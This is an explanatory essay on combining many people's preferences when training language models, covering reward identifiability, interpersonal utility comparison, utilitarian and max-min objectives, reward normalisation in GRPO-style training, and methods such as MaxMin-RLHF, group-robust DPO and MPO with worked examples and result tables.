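Even unlimited data on one person does not fully determine their reward function. Someone in M who always picks a would do the same if c were worth 0.9 or 0.1 to them instead of 0.6. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out exactly what each kind of data cannot determine about a reward function. Data on optimal behaviour can distinguish two reward functions only if they make different actions optimal.

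If we know how a person ranks all lotteries over outcomes, their returns are fixed up to a positive scale and a shift. For example, returns of $J$ and $5J+3$ rank all policies the same way, so no choice between policies can distinguish them. Alamdari and colleagues base their argument against summing rewards on this ambiguity. They describe it as what remains unknown after observing someone's behaviour, but this understates the problem because optimal behaviour alone reveals less than a full ranking of policies.

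Perfectly consistent choices would reveal only the order of a person's preferences. Noisy comparisons seem to reveal more, because under the Bradley-Terry model the choice probabilities depend on the size of the gap between two returns. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) gives a theorem that these probabilities determine the returns up to an added constant, which fixes their scale. But Skalse and colleagues warn that recovering the scale depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, and their theorem takes the noise level as given.

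Two labellers show why the noise level matters. The first picks a over b 90% of the time, and the second 60%. Write $u_i$ for labeller $i$'s true values and $\kappa_i$ for the precision of their choices. Then

$$\kappa_i\,\big(u_i(a)-u_i(b)\big)=\log\frac{\Pr(i\text{ picks }a)}{\Pr(i\text{ picks }b)},$$

which is $\log 9\approx2.20$ for the first labeller and $\log 1.5\approx0.41$ for the second. The first may care 5.4 times as much about the difference, or may care equally and choose 5.4 times as precisely. Reward models set $\kappa$ to 1 for everyone, so a careful labeller looks like someone with strong feelings. The reverse also holds, as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out: doubling the noise is equivalent to halving every difference in return, and a person who was right 90% of the time is then right 75% of the time.

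More comparisons don't solve this, because the same $\kappa_i$ multiplies every gap that one person has. They can show that the first labeller's preference for a over b is twice as strong as their preference for c over b, but comparing two people requires outside information, such as a question on which their stakes are known to be equal. Halpern and colleagues mention response times in their survey as a possible signal of how strongly people feel. The problem is worse for perfectly consistent people, like the ten in the example. Their log-odds are infinite, so the fitted gaps grow until regularisation or the end of training stops them, and the training settings determine their scale.

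### Can one person's reward be weighed against another's?

Economists argued about whether satisfaction can be compared between people long before anyone trained a reward model. In the 1930s Lionel Robbins held that no observation could show that one person's satisfaction was greater than another's. He retold a story about a Brahmin who rejected Bentham's utilitarianism, saying he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin but thought no demonstration could settle the disagreement. On this view, treating people as equally capable of satisfaction is an ethical decision that can't be derived from science.

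John Harsanyi, who defended utilitarianism in the 1950s, replied that people make such comparisons constantly, by imagining themselves in another person's position with that person's tastes. He assumed that people in similar circumstances who behave alike also have similar feelings, unless there is evidence otherwise. He accepted that this can't be tested, but neither can the belief that other people have feelings, which few sceptics give up. Noise in labellers' choices complicates this reply, because two labellers who behave differently may have different feelings or may only differ in how carefully they label.

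Amartya Sen argued in 1970 that rough comparisons can still be useful. We can be confident that the Romans lost more from the burning of Rome than Nero gained, without knowing an exact exchange rate between his pleasure and theirs. Sen proposed allowing a range of exchange rates and accepting the conclusions that hold across the whole range. Suppose the second labeller had picked b 60% of the time, putting the two labellers in conflict. The first labeller would have more at stake unless the first's choices were over 5.4 times as precise as the second's. We can therefore conclude that the first has more at stake if we believe precision varies by a factor of three at most, but not if we allow a factor of ten.

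In practice, developers adopt a convention, and each convention treats something as equal across people.

| Convention | What it treats as equal | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use fitted Bradley-Terry rewards as they are | Precision of choice | Careless labellers count for less |
| Take 0–100 ratings at face value | Use of the rating scale | Habitual high scorers look better off |
| Rescale each person's worst outcome to 0 and best to 1 | Distance from worst to best | People with little at stake count as much as people with a lot |
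| Rescale each person's rewards to the same standard deviation | Spread over a sample of responses | The result depends on the sample |

Alamdari and colleagues rescale each person's returns to run from 0 to 1 by subtracting the lowest attainable return and dividing by the difference between the highest and lowest. They leave out anyone who is indifferent between all policies. Rescaling doesn't change the results of their own rules, which use only each person's ordering of policies, but it can change which policy wins under a rule that adds up people's returns.

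It also makes the scale depend on options that nobody will choose. Suppose the model could give a fourth answer, d, worth −1 to each member of M and 0 to each member of N. After rescaling, M's values for a, c and b change from 1, 0.6 and 0 to 1, 0.8 and 0.5, while N's stay the same. The gap between a and b has halved for M, although nobody's opinion of a or b has changed. A language model's worst possible response is some garbled or vile text, and nobody can search every response to find it, so in practice the zero point depends on which responses the developer happened to sample.

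The convention is easier to defend as a political principle than as a measurement. It gives everyone the same maximum stake, much as one person, one vote ignores how strongly voters feel. A developer who adopts it for this reason isn't claiming to measure anyone's satisfaction, but has to accept that one person's trivial preference can offset another's serious one.

### What a group's average hides

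A group's reward model pools its members' preferences, as pooled RLHF does with everyone's, so a minority within the group can lose out just as N did among the ten.

A group's average also doesn't show how benefits are spread among its members, so a rule that protects the worst-off group may not protect everyone in it. In an example from Halpern and colleagues' survey, one response is worth 2 to everybody, and another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. If these people form one group, its average is 2 for both responses. A rule that protects the worst-off group treats the two responses as equally good, even though half of the group does worse under the second.

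Disagreement within a group also distorts comparisons between groups. Suppose six members of a group always pick a and the other four always pick b. Together they pick a 60% of the time, so the group's fitted reward gap is 0.41, the same as the hesitant labeller's above. The divided group therefore looks nearly indifferent, even if each member cares a great deal. A rule that adds up group rewards then gives it little influence on that question.

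Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per person can't distinguish a population of indifferent people from one split evenly between strong opposing views, because each response wins half the time in both. Two comparisons per person are enough to tell them apart, under some conditions on the form of people's rewards. For example, if everyone answers the same question twice, people with strong views give the same answer both times, while indifferent people do so only half the time.

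## What happens when the policy maximises the sum of rewards?

The utilitarian objective is to maximise the weighted sum of people's returns, $\sum_i w_i J_i(\pi)$, where $w_i$ is the weight on person $i$'s return. This sum is easy to compute, and a theorem shows that anyone who accepts a few plausible conditions has to use it.

### Many reward functions become one

Because returns are linear in the occupancy measure, the sum over people can move inside the sum over states and actions:

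$$\sum_i w_i J_i(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\omega_\pi(s,a)\Big(\sum_i w_i R_i(s,a)\Big).$$

The expression in brackets is an ordinary reward function, so a developer can add up everyone's rewards for each action and run any standard reinforcement learning algorithm on the total. The size of the linear programme doesn't depend on the number of people.

This also works for language models, where each response's score $\sum_i w_i r_i(x,y)$ replaces the single reward in the formula for the optimal KL-penalised policy. Neither the worst-off person's return nor the product of returns can be broken down into per-response scores in this way, so rules based on them need additional methods.

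The sum of expected rewards is linear in the policy's probabilities, and the possible policies form a polytope whose corners are the deterministic policies. A linear function on a polytope always has a maximum at a corner, so some deterministic policy always maximises the sum. Maximising the sum therefore never requires randomising between answers, even when randomising would divide the benefits more evenly.

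### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for adding up utilities comes from Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*. It concerns a planner who ranks lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes, on behalf of a group. Mongin (1994) gives a compact statement with three assumptions:

- **Each person maximises expected utility.** This follows from a few consistency conditions. The most important, independence, requires that someone who prefers lottery $p$ to lottery $q$ also prefers a mixture of $p$ and any third lottery to the same mixture of $q$ and that lottery.
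- **The planner maximises expected utility too**, with some utility function $W$.
- **Pareto indifference holds.** If everybody is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the planner.

It follows that $W=\sum_i a_iU_i+b$ for some constants $a_i$ and $b$, where $U_i$ is person $i$'s utility function. The first two assumptions make every utility function linear in the probabilities. The third means that the planner's value for a lottery can depend only on the individuals' values for it. A linear function that depends only on other linear functions must be a weighted sum of them plus a constant. The same reasoning applies to policies, with occupancy measures in place of lotteries. Pareto indifference doesn't exclude negative weights, but we can choose positive ones if the planner also prefers any lottery that somebody prefers and nobody opposes.

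Wojtowicz and colleagues cite the theorem as their reason for considering only weighted sums in alignment. The most disputed assumption is the second. In the ten-person example, answers a and b each leave one group with 0, so a planner who looks only at the worse-off group is indifferent between them. But this planner strictly prefers a coin flip between the two, which gives each group 0.5 in expectation. Independence rules out this preference because it implies that a mix of two equally good options is no better than either one. People who think the coin flip is fairer will reject independence for the planner, even if they accept it for their own choices.

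A forum post, *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, takes the opposite view. (CEV, coherent extrapolated volition, is roughly what humanity would want if it knew more.) It argues that the axioms are so basic that anyone whose intuition about equality conflicts with them should give up the intuition. But the planner's independence axiom is itself an intuition about fairness, and it is not obviously more reliable than the one about equality.

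Another objection is that the numbers may not measure well-being. The value of 0.6 that someone in M gives to c comes from choices between gambles, so it could reflect caution about risk as much as satisfaction with c. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* notes that the theorem may not support utilitarianism at all unless the numbers are connected to well-being, a point that the philosopher John Broome calls the standard objection. Sen made similar criticisms in 1977 and 1986. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) reply by starting from a utilitarian ranking of riskless outcomes. If that ranking extends to lotteries in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's conditions, the planner must use a weighted version of the utilitarian sum. A critic could reject this reply by refusing to accept that the ranking extends in this way.

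Even if we accept every axiom, the theorem doesn't determine the weights. Mongin (2010) obtains a symmetric formula by adding anonymity, the condition that it doesn't matter who holds which utility function, and the comparison between people comes from a further assumption about units. Without such additions, the theorem allows every Pareto-optimal policy, because each one maximises the sum for some set of positive weights. This is why researchers can explore the Pareto front by varying the weights. The theorem does require consistency, so a planner who gives N a weight of 0.3 on one question has to use the same weight on the next.

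### Weights and scales

The population weights are 0.7 for M and 0.3 for N. The first row of the table gives each answer's weighted total in the ten-person example, and the other rows differ only in the scale of someone's rewards.

| | a | b | c | Chosen answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original rewards | **0.70** | 0.30 | 0.60 | a |
| N's rewards doubled | 0.70 | 0.60 | **0.78** | c |
| N's rewards multiplied by four | 0.70 | **1.20** | 1.14 | b |
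| M's rewards rescaled after adding an unwanted answer d | 0.70 | 0.65 | **0.74** | c |

Maximising the sum of the original rewards leads to a, which gives M a return of 1 and N a return of 0. Doubling N's rewards leads to c, which gives each of them 0.6 on the original scale, although nobody's preferences have changed. The result changes from a to c when N's multiplier passes about 1.56, and from c to b when it passes 3.5.

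In the last row, answer d from the previous section has been added, and everyone's rewards run from 0 to 1. Adding d compresses M's other values enough for c to overtake a, even though nobody would choose d.

Weights and scales are interchangeable because $w_i\,(kR_i)=(k\,w_i)\,R_i$. Doubling the rewards of the three people in N has the same effect as counting each of them twice, so they count as six people against the other seven. Equal weights therefore don't guarantee people equal influence, which also depends on the scales, and people's choices between policies can't reveal those scales. Adding a constant to someone's rewards doesn't affect which policy is chosen, since it changes the total by the same amount for every policy.

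If rewards are scaled correctly, maximising their sum avoids a failure of pooled RLHF. When c is worth 0.8 to everyone, maximising the sum selects c, while pooled training on perfectly consistent choices stays at a. Maximising a weighted sum can still leave N with nothing, so Wojtowicz and colleagues also consider adding welfare floors.

### Normalising rewards during training

Many developers now train language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has a rescaling step built in. For each prompt, GRPO samples several responses and scores them. (The "group" in its name is this set of responses, not a set of people.) It then converts each score $r_j$ into an advantage,

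$$A_j=\frac{r_j-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

with the mean and standard deviation taken over the sampled responses. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

The usual practice with several reward functions is to add them up and then normalise the total. Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (*GDPO*; Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead normalises each reward function separately over the sampled responses, adds the results, and then rescales the totals across the whole training batch.

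The order matters most when there are only two sampled responses. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that dividing by the standard deviation then keeps only the sign of the reward difference. Let $\Delta_i$ be person $i$'s reward for the first response minus their reward for the second. Up to a constant factor, the first response's advantage is

$$\text{sum, then normalise: }\ \text{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i\Delta_i\Big),\qquad\text{normalise, then sum: }\ \sum_i w_i\,\text{sign}(\Delta_i).$$

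The formula on the right is a weighted majority vote. Suppose c is worth 0.8 to everyone and the model samples a and c. Each member of M prefers a by 0.2, and each member of N prefers c by 0.8. Summing first gives $0.7\times0.2-0.3\times0.8=-0.10$, which favours c. Normalising first gives $0.7-0.3=0.4$, which favours a.

Either order of summing and normalising therefore implies a comparison between people. Summing first uses the rewards as given, so people whose rewards vary more have more influence. Normalising first gives everyone's rewards the same spread on every prompt, so someone who hardly cares about a question counts as much as someone for whom it is vital, but doubling N's rewards doesn't change the result. With more than two samples, normalising first preserves some of the relative strength of each person's preferences, but the spread is still the same for everyone.

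Liu and colleagues had a different reason for normalising each reward before summing. If two rewards can each be 0 or 1, summing first gives the same advantages whether the better of two responses earns one point more or two. Normalising first doubles the advantage in the two-point case. They also claim that normalising first distinguishes three responses that score (1, 1, 0) on one criterion and (0, 0, 1) on the other, and so have the same total. With equal weights it doesn't, because the normalised rewards cancel whenever two reward functions are perfect opposites.

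The method was tested on criteria such as correctness, format and length, not on people's rewards. The table shows results for two small models (AIME is a mathematics competition).

| Test | Before training | Sum, then normalise | Normalise, then sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool use: accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| Tool use: correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| AIME: correct answers | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
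| AIME: responses over the length limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |

Scale may explain part of the difference in tool use, because the correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1. The paper's description of its method as consistently better is slightly too strong, since summing first was up to 0.9 percentage points more accurate on some tests with larger models. Others have adopted the method, including *APE* (2026), which trains models to improve prompts for image generation, but its rewards also represent criteria rather than people.

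Changing the weights often had little effect. When Liu and colleagues reduced the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, the share of overlong AIME responses moved by at most 1.3 points, and it rose clearly only at 0.25. They attribute this to length being much easier to learn than correctness. Changing the weights can also have little effect when a linear objective is optimised exactly. In the ten-person example, the best answer is a for every weight on M between 0.6 and 1. In either case, a group's weight can be a poor guide to its influence on the trained model.

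Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, normalise rewards over a longer period than ordinary GRPO does. Each prompt has one user, and the method keeps a running mean $\mu_p$ and standard deviation $\sigma_p$ of all rewards seen so far for that user's preference group $p$. A response with reward $R$ gets the advantage $(R-\mu_p)/\sigma_p$. Ordinary GRPO gives every prompt the same spread of advantages. With this method, a prompt has little influence on training if its sampled responses barely differ in reward, and more if they differ a lot. This treats groups as having equal stakes on average but lets the stakes vary between questions.

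A worked example used to argue against ordinary GRPO doesn't support the new method. If a group's responses pass a test with probability $\rho$, the average size of a GRPO advantage is about $2\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)}$, which is 0.6 for pass rates of 10% and 90% and 1 for a pass rate of 50%. Groups with extreme pass rates therefore influence training less. But the new formula gives the same advantages when it uses the group's own mean $\rho$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)}$. The methods differ only if pass rates vary between a group's prompts, or because a few samples give noisy estimates.

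The experimental evidence is better. On a film recommendation task with ten clusters of users grouped by age, gender and occupation, Wang and colleagues report 75.7% accuracy for their method, against 71.9% for ordinary GRPO. The gap between the best-served and worst-served clusters narrowed from 12.5 to 11.3 points. With random clusters, the method brought no gain. But the model is given each user's profile, so it can recommend different films to different people. The conflict between M and N would remain for a model that lacked this information and had to give them both the same answer.

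### When people disagree about the facts

Everything so far assumes that people want different things but agree on how the world works. Harsanyi's theorem needs them to agree, because everyone in it uses the same probabilities. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows what goes wrong when their beliefs differ. Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green.

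A policy could give Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green. Alice expects $0.9\times30=27$ by her own beliefs, and Bob expects the same by his. Both prefer this to an even split, which gives them 20 each.

A robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum after seeing the cake cannot give both Alice and Bob an expected reward of 27. If Alice's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot always splits the cake. Above 2/3 she always gets all of it, and below 1/3 Bob does. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two of these divisions tie, but even if the robot breaks the tie by the cake's colour, either Alice or Bob expects at most 20.

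To find the Pareto-optimal policies, we have to weigh whole policies before anyone sees the cake, using each person's own probabilities. Write $P_j(o)$ for the probability that person $j$ gives to observation $o$, and $\mathbb{E}_j$ for an expectation under that person's beliefs. The weighted sum then splits into one term for each observation:

$$\sum_j w_j\,\mathbb{E}_j[U_j]=\sum_o\Big(w_1P_1(o)\,\mathbb{E}_1[U_1\mid o]+w_2P_2(o)\,\mathbb{E}_2[U_2\mid o]\Big).$$

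The robot can maximise each term separately, so after seeing $o$ it should give person $j$ a weight proportional to $w_jP_j(o)$. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, seeing a red cake raises Alice's weight to 90%, which is above 2/3, so she gets the whole cake. If they had been only 60% sure of their predictions, the weights would have stayed between the thresholds and the robot would have split the cake.

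Critch and Russell prove the general version for decisions over many steps. At each step, the policy multiplies each person's starting weight by the probability that person's beliefs gave to everything the system has observed so far. People whose predictions come true therefore gain influence over the system's goals as well as its forecasts. If everyone has the same beliefs, the relative weights never change, and the result is Harsanyi's fixed sum.

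The computation again reduces to a single problem, in which a weighted coin flip decides at the start whether Alice's or Bob's description of the world is true, and only that person's rewards count. The best policy for this problem is Pareto optimal for the two of them, as long as both have positive weights.

It is less clear whether such a policy is desirable, because both people can expect to win the bet only if at least one of them is wrong. An outsider who thinks the cake is red with probability $p$ expects the bet to produce a total of $30p+30(1-p)=30$ for any $p$, while an even split produces 40. Pareto optimality judged by each person's own beliefs therefore conflicts with maximising the total expected under any shared belief. A developer who thinks someone is mistaken has a reason to prefer the split, but would have to override a bet that both people want.

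*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) tested the idea in a small grid world. One person wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed that its moves always succeeded. The other wanted goal 2 and believed that each move failed with probability 0.2. When every move did succeed, the agent first headed for goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight moves. Each success multiplied the odds in favour of the first person by $1/0.8=1.25$, so eight raised them about sixfold.

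In a world where moves could fail, the first move failed. The first person had considered this impossible, so their weight fell to zero and could never recover. Anyone who is certain of something risks losing all influence if it turns out to be false.

Desai and colleagues also estimated what the losing person would expect at each step by simulating the rest of the run under that person's beliefs. This expectation dropped sharply once the agent turned away from the person's goal, and Desai and colleagues warn that someone in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation. Critch and Russell's theorem covers a policy that people fix in advance, and they leave open the case where people keep some control over the system afterwards.

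## What happens when the policy protects the worst-off group?

Maximising a sum can leave a group with nothing if enough other people gain. The max-min objective judges a policy only by the return of whoever does worst under it:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_i\ J_i(\pi),$$

where $i$ can run over people or over groups. In the ten-person example, the max-min policy always answers c, which gives everybody 0.6, because any move along the Pareto front away from c pushes one group below that.

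Because the objective considers only the worst-off, it can rate a good policy and a poor one equally. Suppose a third group, L, gets 0.5 from every answer. No policy can raise the lowest return above 0.5, so a coin flip between a and b, which gives everyone 0.5, ties with c, which gives M and N 0.6. Leximin (lexicographic max-min) breaks such ties by maximising the lowest return, then the second lowest among the remaining policies, and so on. Here it picks c. A leximin policy is always Pareto optimal, because raising one person's return without lowering anyone else's would improve the sorted list of returns.

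### Computing the policy

For an environment small enough to write out, max-min is a linear programme. Add one unknown, $t$, to stand for the lowest return:

$$\max_{\omega,\,t}\ t\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{s,a}\omega(s,a)R_i(s,a)\ \ge\ t\ \text{ for every } i,$$

with $\omega$ in the occupancy polytope. This has one more unknown than the programme for the sum, and one more constraint per person.

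*Achieving Fairness in Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes Using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains why to work with occupancy measures. When the objective is a sum of returns, backward induction can find the best action at the last step, then at the step before, and so on. This works because the best way to continue from a state doesn't depend on what happened elsewhere. Under max-min it does, because whether the system should favor M or N in one state depends on who is worse off overall.

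The best policy may also have to randomise, which is never necessary when maximising a sum of rewards. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) has an example with one state and three actions, which give two parties rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) per step. The best deterministic policy always takes the third action, so each party gets 1 per step. Choosing between the other two actions with equal probability gives each party an average of 1.5.

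### Weights chosen by an adversary

The lowest of several returns is also the lowest weighted average of them, because putting all the weight on the smallest number gives that number. So we can picture a developer who chooses a policy and an adversary who then chooses the weights to make the total as low as possible. Both choices enter the total linearly, so the minimax theorem lets us swap their order:

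$$\max_\pi\min_i J_i(\pi)\;=\;\min_{w}\,\max_\pi\,\sum_i w_iJ_i(\pi),\qquad w_i\ge0,\ \sum_i w_i=1.$$

The right side is a utilitarian objective whose weights make the best attainable total as small as possible. If M has weight $w$ in the ten-person example, answers a, b and c are worth $w$, $1-w$ and 0.6. The best total is smallest, at 0.6, for any $w$ from 0.4 to 0.6, and strictly between those values c is the only best answer.

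Park and colleagues prove that the best weighted total is a convex function of the weights, so a simple search finds the minimum. The search solves the weighted problem, shifts weight towards the groups that did badly, and repeats.

But knowing the weights isn't always enough to find the policy. In the example with three actions, the adversary's weights are one half each, and the first two actions tie at 1.5. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm may settle on either, which leaves one party with nothing. Park and colleagues solve this by adding a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability. With a small bonus, the policy takes each of the first two actions almost half the time.

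In fine-tuning, the KL penalty does the same job. For any fixed weights the penalised objective has exactly one optimum, so the max-min policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i w_i^*\,r_i(x,y)\Big),$$

where $w^*$ are the adversary's weights. The weights are the same for every prompt, because the objective concerns each group's average over all prompts. A group can therefore lose badly on one topic if it does well enough on others.

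### Who counts as worst off?

To identify the worst-off group, a developer has to compare levels of satisfaction between people. Suppose the reward model for N outputs values twice as large as before. Answer c now appears to give N 1.2 and M only 0.6, so M looks worse off and the policy shifts towards a. It settles on c 62.5% of the time and a 37.5% of the time, which gives both groups an apparent return of 0.75. On the original scales, M's return is 0.75, but N's has fallen by more than a third, from 0.6 to 0.375, because N appeared to be better off. Doubling N's rewards moved the utilitarian policy the other way, from a to c.

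With a KL penalty, the result is similar. If $\beta=0.1$ and the reference policy gives each of the three answers probability 1/3, the adversary's weights are about 0.74 on M and 0.26 on N, and the returns are 0.74 and 0.37 on the original scales.

Adding a constant to one group's rewards can also change the max-min policy, although it doesn't change which policy maximizes the sum. If 1 is added to all of N's rewards, answer a appears to give both groups 1. The max-min policy then always answers a, and N really gets 0. Comparisons don't determine this constant, so reward models don't show which group is worst off until the developer chooses a zero point for each group.

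### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty and colleagues applied the max-min objective to language models in 2024. Their method starts with one reward model per group, which they get by clustering the labellers, and then repeats three steps:

1. Estimate each group's average reward under the current model.
2. Find the group with the lowest.
3. Make one update that raises this group's reward, minus the usual KL penalty. The update uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far each step can move the policy.

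Each update serves only the group that is behind, and that group changes during training. While N is behind, the updates favour b and c, and while M is behind, they favour a and c, so c gains in both cases. Over many updates, the share of updates that serve a group acts as its weight in the formula above. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) points out that the method was published without performance guarantees. The published loop also does not put the groups' rewards on a common scale.

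The smaller of the two experiments used GPT-2 and the film reviews described earlier, with 80% of the preference data from the group that wanted positive reviews and 20% from the group that wanted short ones. Pooled RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while the max-min model produced positive, short ones. This shows that pooling can leave a group's preference unmet even when it is easy to satisfy. The experiment is a weak test of how the max-min method handles conflicting preferences, because a review can easily be both positive and short.

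The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, and the three datasets from the clustering test, in which GPT-4 simulated the labellers. On 50 instructions, GPT-4 also judged each trained model's answers against those of the untrained Tulu2-7B. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won by each group's standards. The ratios are the relative sizes of groups A and B in the pooled data.

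| Training | Set 1: A | Set 1: B | Set 2: A | Set 2: B | Set 3: A | Set 3: B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Max-min | 57.5 | 60.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 57.8 | 55.6 |
| Pooled, 1:1 | 56.0 | 52.0 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 55.9 | 52.6 |
| Pooled, 10:1 | 55.1 | 45.1 | 54.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 | 45.0 |

The comparison with pooled training at 1:1 is less impressive than the one with the 10:1 models but fairer, because the simulated users behind the max-min reward models were split evenly between the groups. Compared with 1:1 pooled training, max-min raised the lower of the two win rates by 0.8 to 5.5 points. With 50 instructions, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points, so none of these gains is convincing alone, though all are in the same direction.

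### Protecting groups without reward models

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) drops the separate reward models. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the comparisons. The formula for the optimal policy implies that a response's reward is $\beta\log(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))$ plus a constant for each prompt. DPO substitutes this reward into the Bradley-Terry model, so the policy serves as its own reward model, and trains the policy to predict people's choices.

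The group-robust version minimises the prediction loss of the group with the highest loss. Each step draws one comparison and multiplies the weight of the group it came from by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss, adjusted for the group's size. It then rescales all the weights to add up to 1 and updates the model in proportion to the drawn group's weight. Groups that the model has predicted badly have more influence on later updates.

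This method differs from the max-min objective above in two ways. First, the worst-off group is the one whose choices the model predicts worst, not the one with the lowest return. These may be different groups. If a group's members answer at random, no model can bring their average loss below $\log 2\approx0.69$, so the algorithm may keep giving them weight that can't help them. Second, Ramesh and colleagues put the group's identity into the prompt, so the model can answer M with a and N with b. They prove that the best policy then has the same form as in ordinary training, because each group can have its own optimum. Protecting the worst-off group matters in this setting only because a real model has limited data and capacity, and may learn some groups' preferences better than others'.

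The main test used survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with between 309 and 712 questions per country. Gemma-2B, a small open model, was trained to prefer each country's most common answer to a randomly chosen alternative. Over five runs, the robust method gave the worst-served country a lower loss and higher accuracy than standard training did, and it narrowed the gaps between countries. The extra weight went to two countries whose answers the model had predicted badly before this stage. If the paper numbers the countries in the order it lists them, one of the two is Japan, which had the most data, so having few comparisons is not the only reason a model serves a group badly.

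### Combining finished models

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, avoid the reinforcement learning stage. They first train one policy $\pi_k$ for each group or criterion. Each of these has the exponential form, so multiplying them together adds up their rewards:

$$\prod_k \pi_k(y\mid x)^{w_k}\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\Big(\frac1\beta\sum_k w_k r_k(x,y)\Big).$$

The combined policy is the max-min optimum if its weights are the ones the adversary chooses. Only these few weights remain to be computed, which takes far less work than retraining the model, but the combined policy needs all the component models in memory.

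MPO also sets a zero point for each group by subtracting $\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{r_k(x,y)/\beta}]$ from its reward. This is the highest KL-penalised value the group could reach on that prompt, so each group scores zero under its own ideal policy $\pi_k$ and less under any other. Group $k$'s score becomes $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)$, so MPO minimises the largest divergence from any group's ideal policy. The worst-off group is now the one furthest below its own best value, which may not be the one with the lowest return.

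The change of zero point reverses the effect of doubling N's rewards. When $\beta$ is close to zero, the correction subtracts each group's highest reward. N's shortfall under c then looks twice as large as M's (0.8 against 0.4), so the policy moves towards b. On the original scales, it ends at about 0.43 for M and 0.71 for N, compared with 0.75 and 0.375 under plain max-min. Developers who say they protect the worst-off group may therefore push the policy in opposite directions, depending on where they place zero.

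Wang and colleagues tested MPO on Qwen 2.5-7B with three criteria (helpful, harmless and humorous). They compared it with MaxMin-RLHF and with reward soups, which averages the parameters of models each trained on one criterion. GPT models again replaced human judges. The table gives win rates against the reference model, in per cent.

| Method | Lowest of three, $\beta=0.1$ | Average of three, $\beta=0.1$ | Lowest of three, $\beta=0.5$ | Average of three, $\beta=0.5$ |
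| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MPO | 46.3 | 51.2 | 53.1 | 55.0 |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 44.6 | 50.7 | 46.1 | 51.6 |
| Reward soups | 44.8 | 53.5 | 50.0 | 51.9 |

MPO had the highest minimum in both settings, as expected. But with the weaker penalty ($\beta=0.1$), it was worse than the reference model on one criterion, and its average was lower than that of reward soups. MPO and MaxMin-RLHF weren't compared under quite the same conditions, because MaxMin-RLHF used existing reward models while MPO's components learned directly from preference data.

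Mukherjee and colleagues call MaxMin-RLHF the de facto framework for fairness between groups with different preferences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) is more cautious, noting that some of the links between social choice and such methods are still at the preprint stage and not settled practice. That caution seems right because these experiments are small.

### Objections

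Max-min ignores group size. With ninety-nine people in M and one in N, the policy still always answers c, so ninety-nine people give up 0.4 each for one person to gain 0.6. Supporters can reply that this is the purpose of the rule, because a majority shouldn't be able to take everything by being large. Ignoring group size also means that nobody gains influence by supplying more labellers. But the result depends heavily on how the groups are defined. Protecting five large groups can produce quite a different policy from protecting every individual.

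Protecting a group with little to gain can also greatly reduce everyone else's reward. Suppose we divide N's rewards by ten, so that a, b and c are worth 0, 0.1 and 0.06 to its members. The max-min policy now answers b 84% of the time and c 16% of the time, and both groups get about 0.094. Compared with always answering c, this gives each member of M 0.51 less and each member of N 0.03 more. An egalitarian might accept this if N's members really are that badly off. But small rewards can also come from the fitting process. As we saw earlier, a group whose members disagree with each other gets a flattened reward model, which would shift the policy in the same way.

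Estimation errors make this worse, because the group with the lowest estimated reward tends to be one whose reward the model has underestimated. Small groups supply the least data, so their estimates are the noisiest. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this with film reviews by varying the minority's share of the data. The minority scored 0.81 under a policy trained with max-min on the true rewards. With estimated rewards, it scored 0.67 when it supplied 20% of the data and 0.59 when it supplied 1%.

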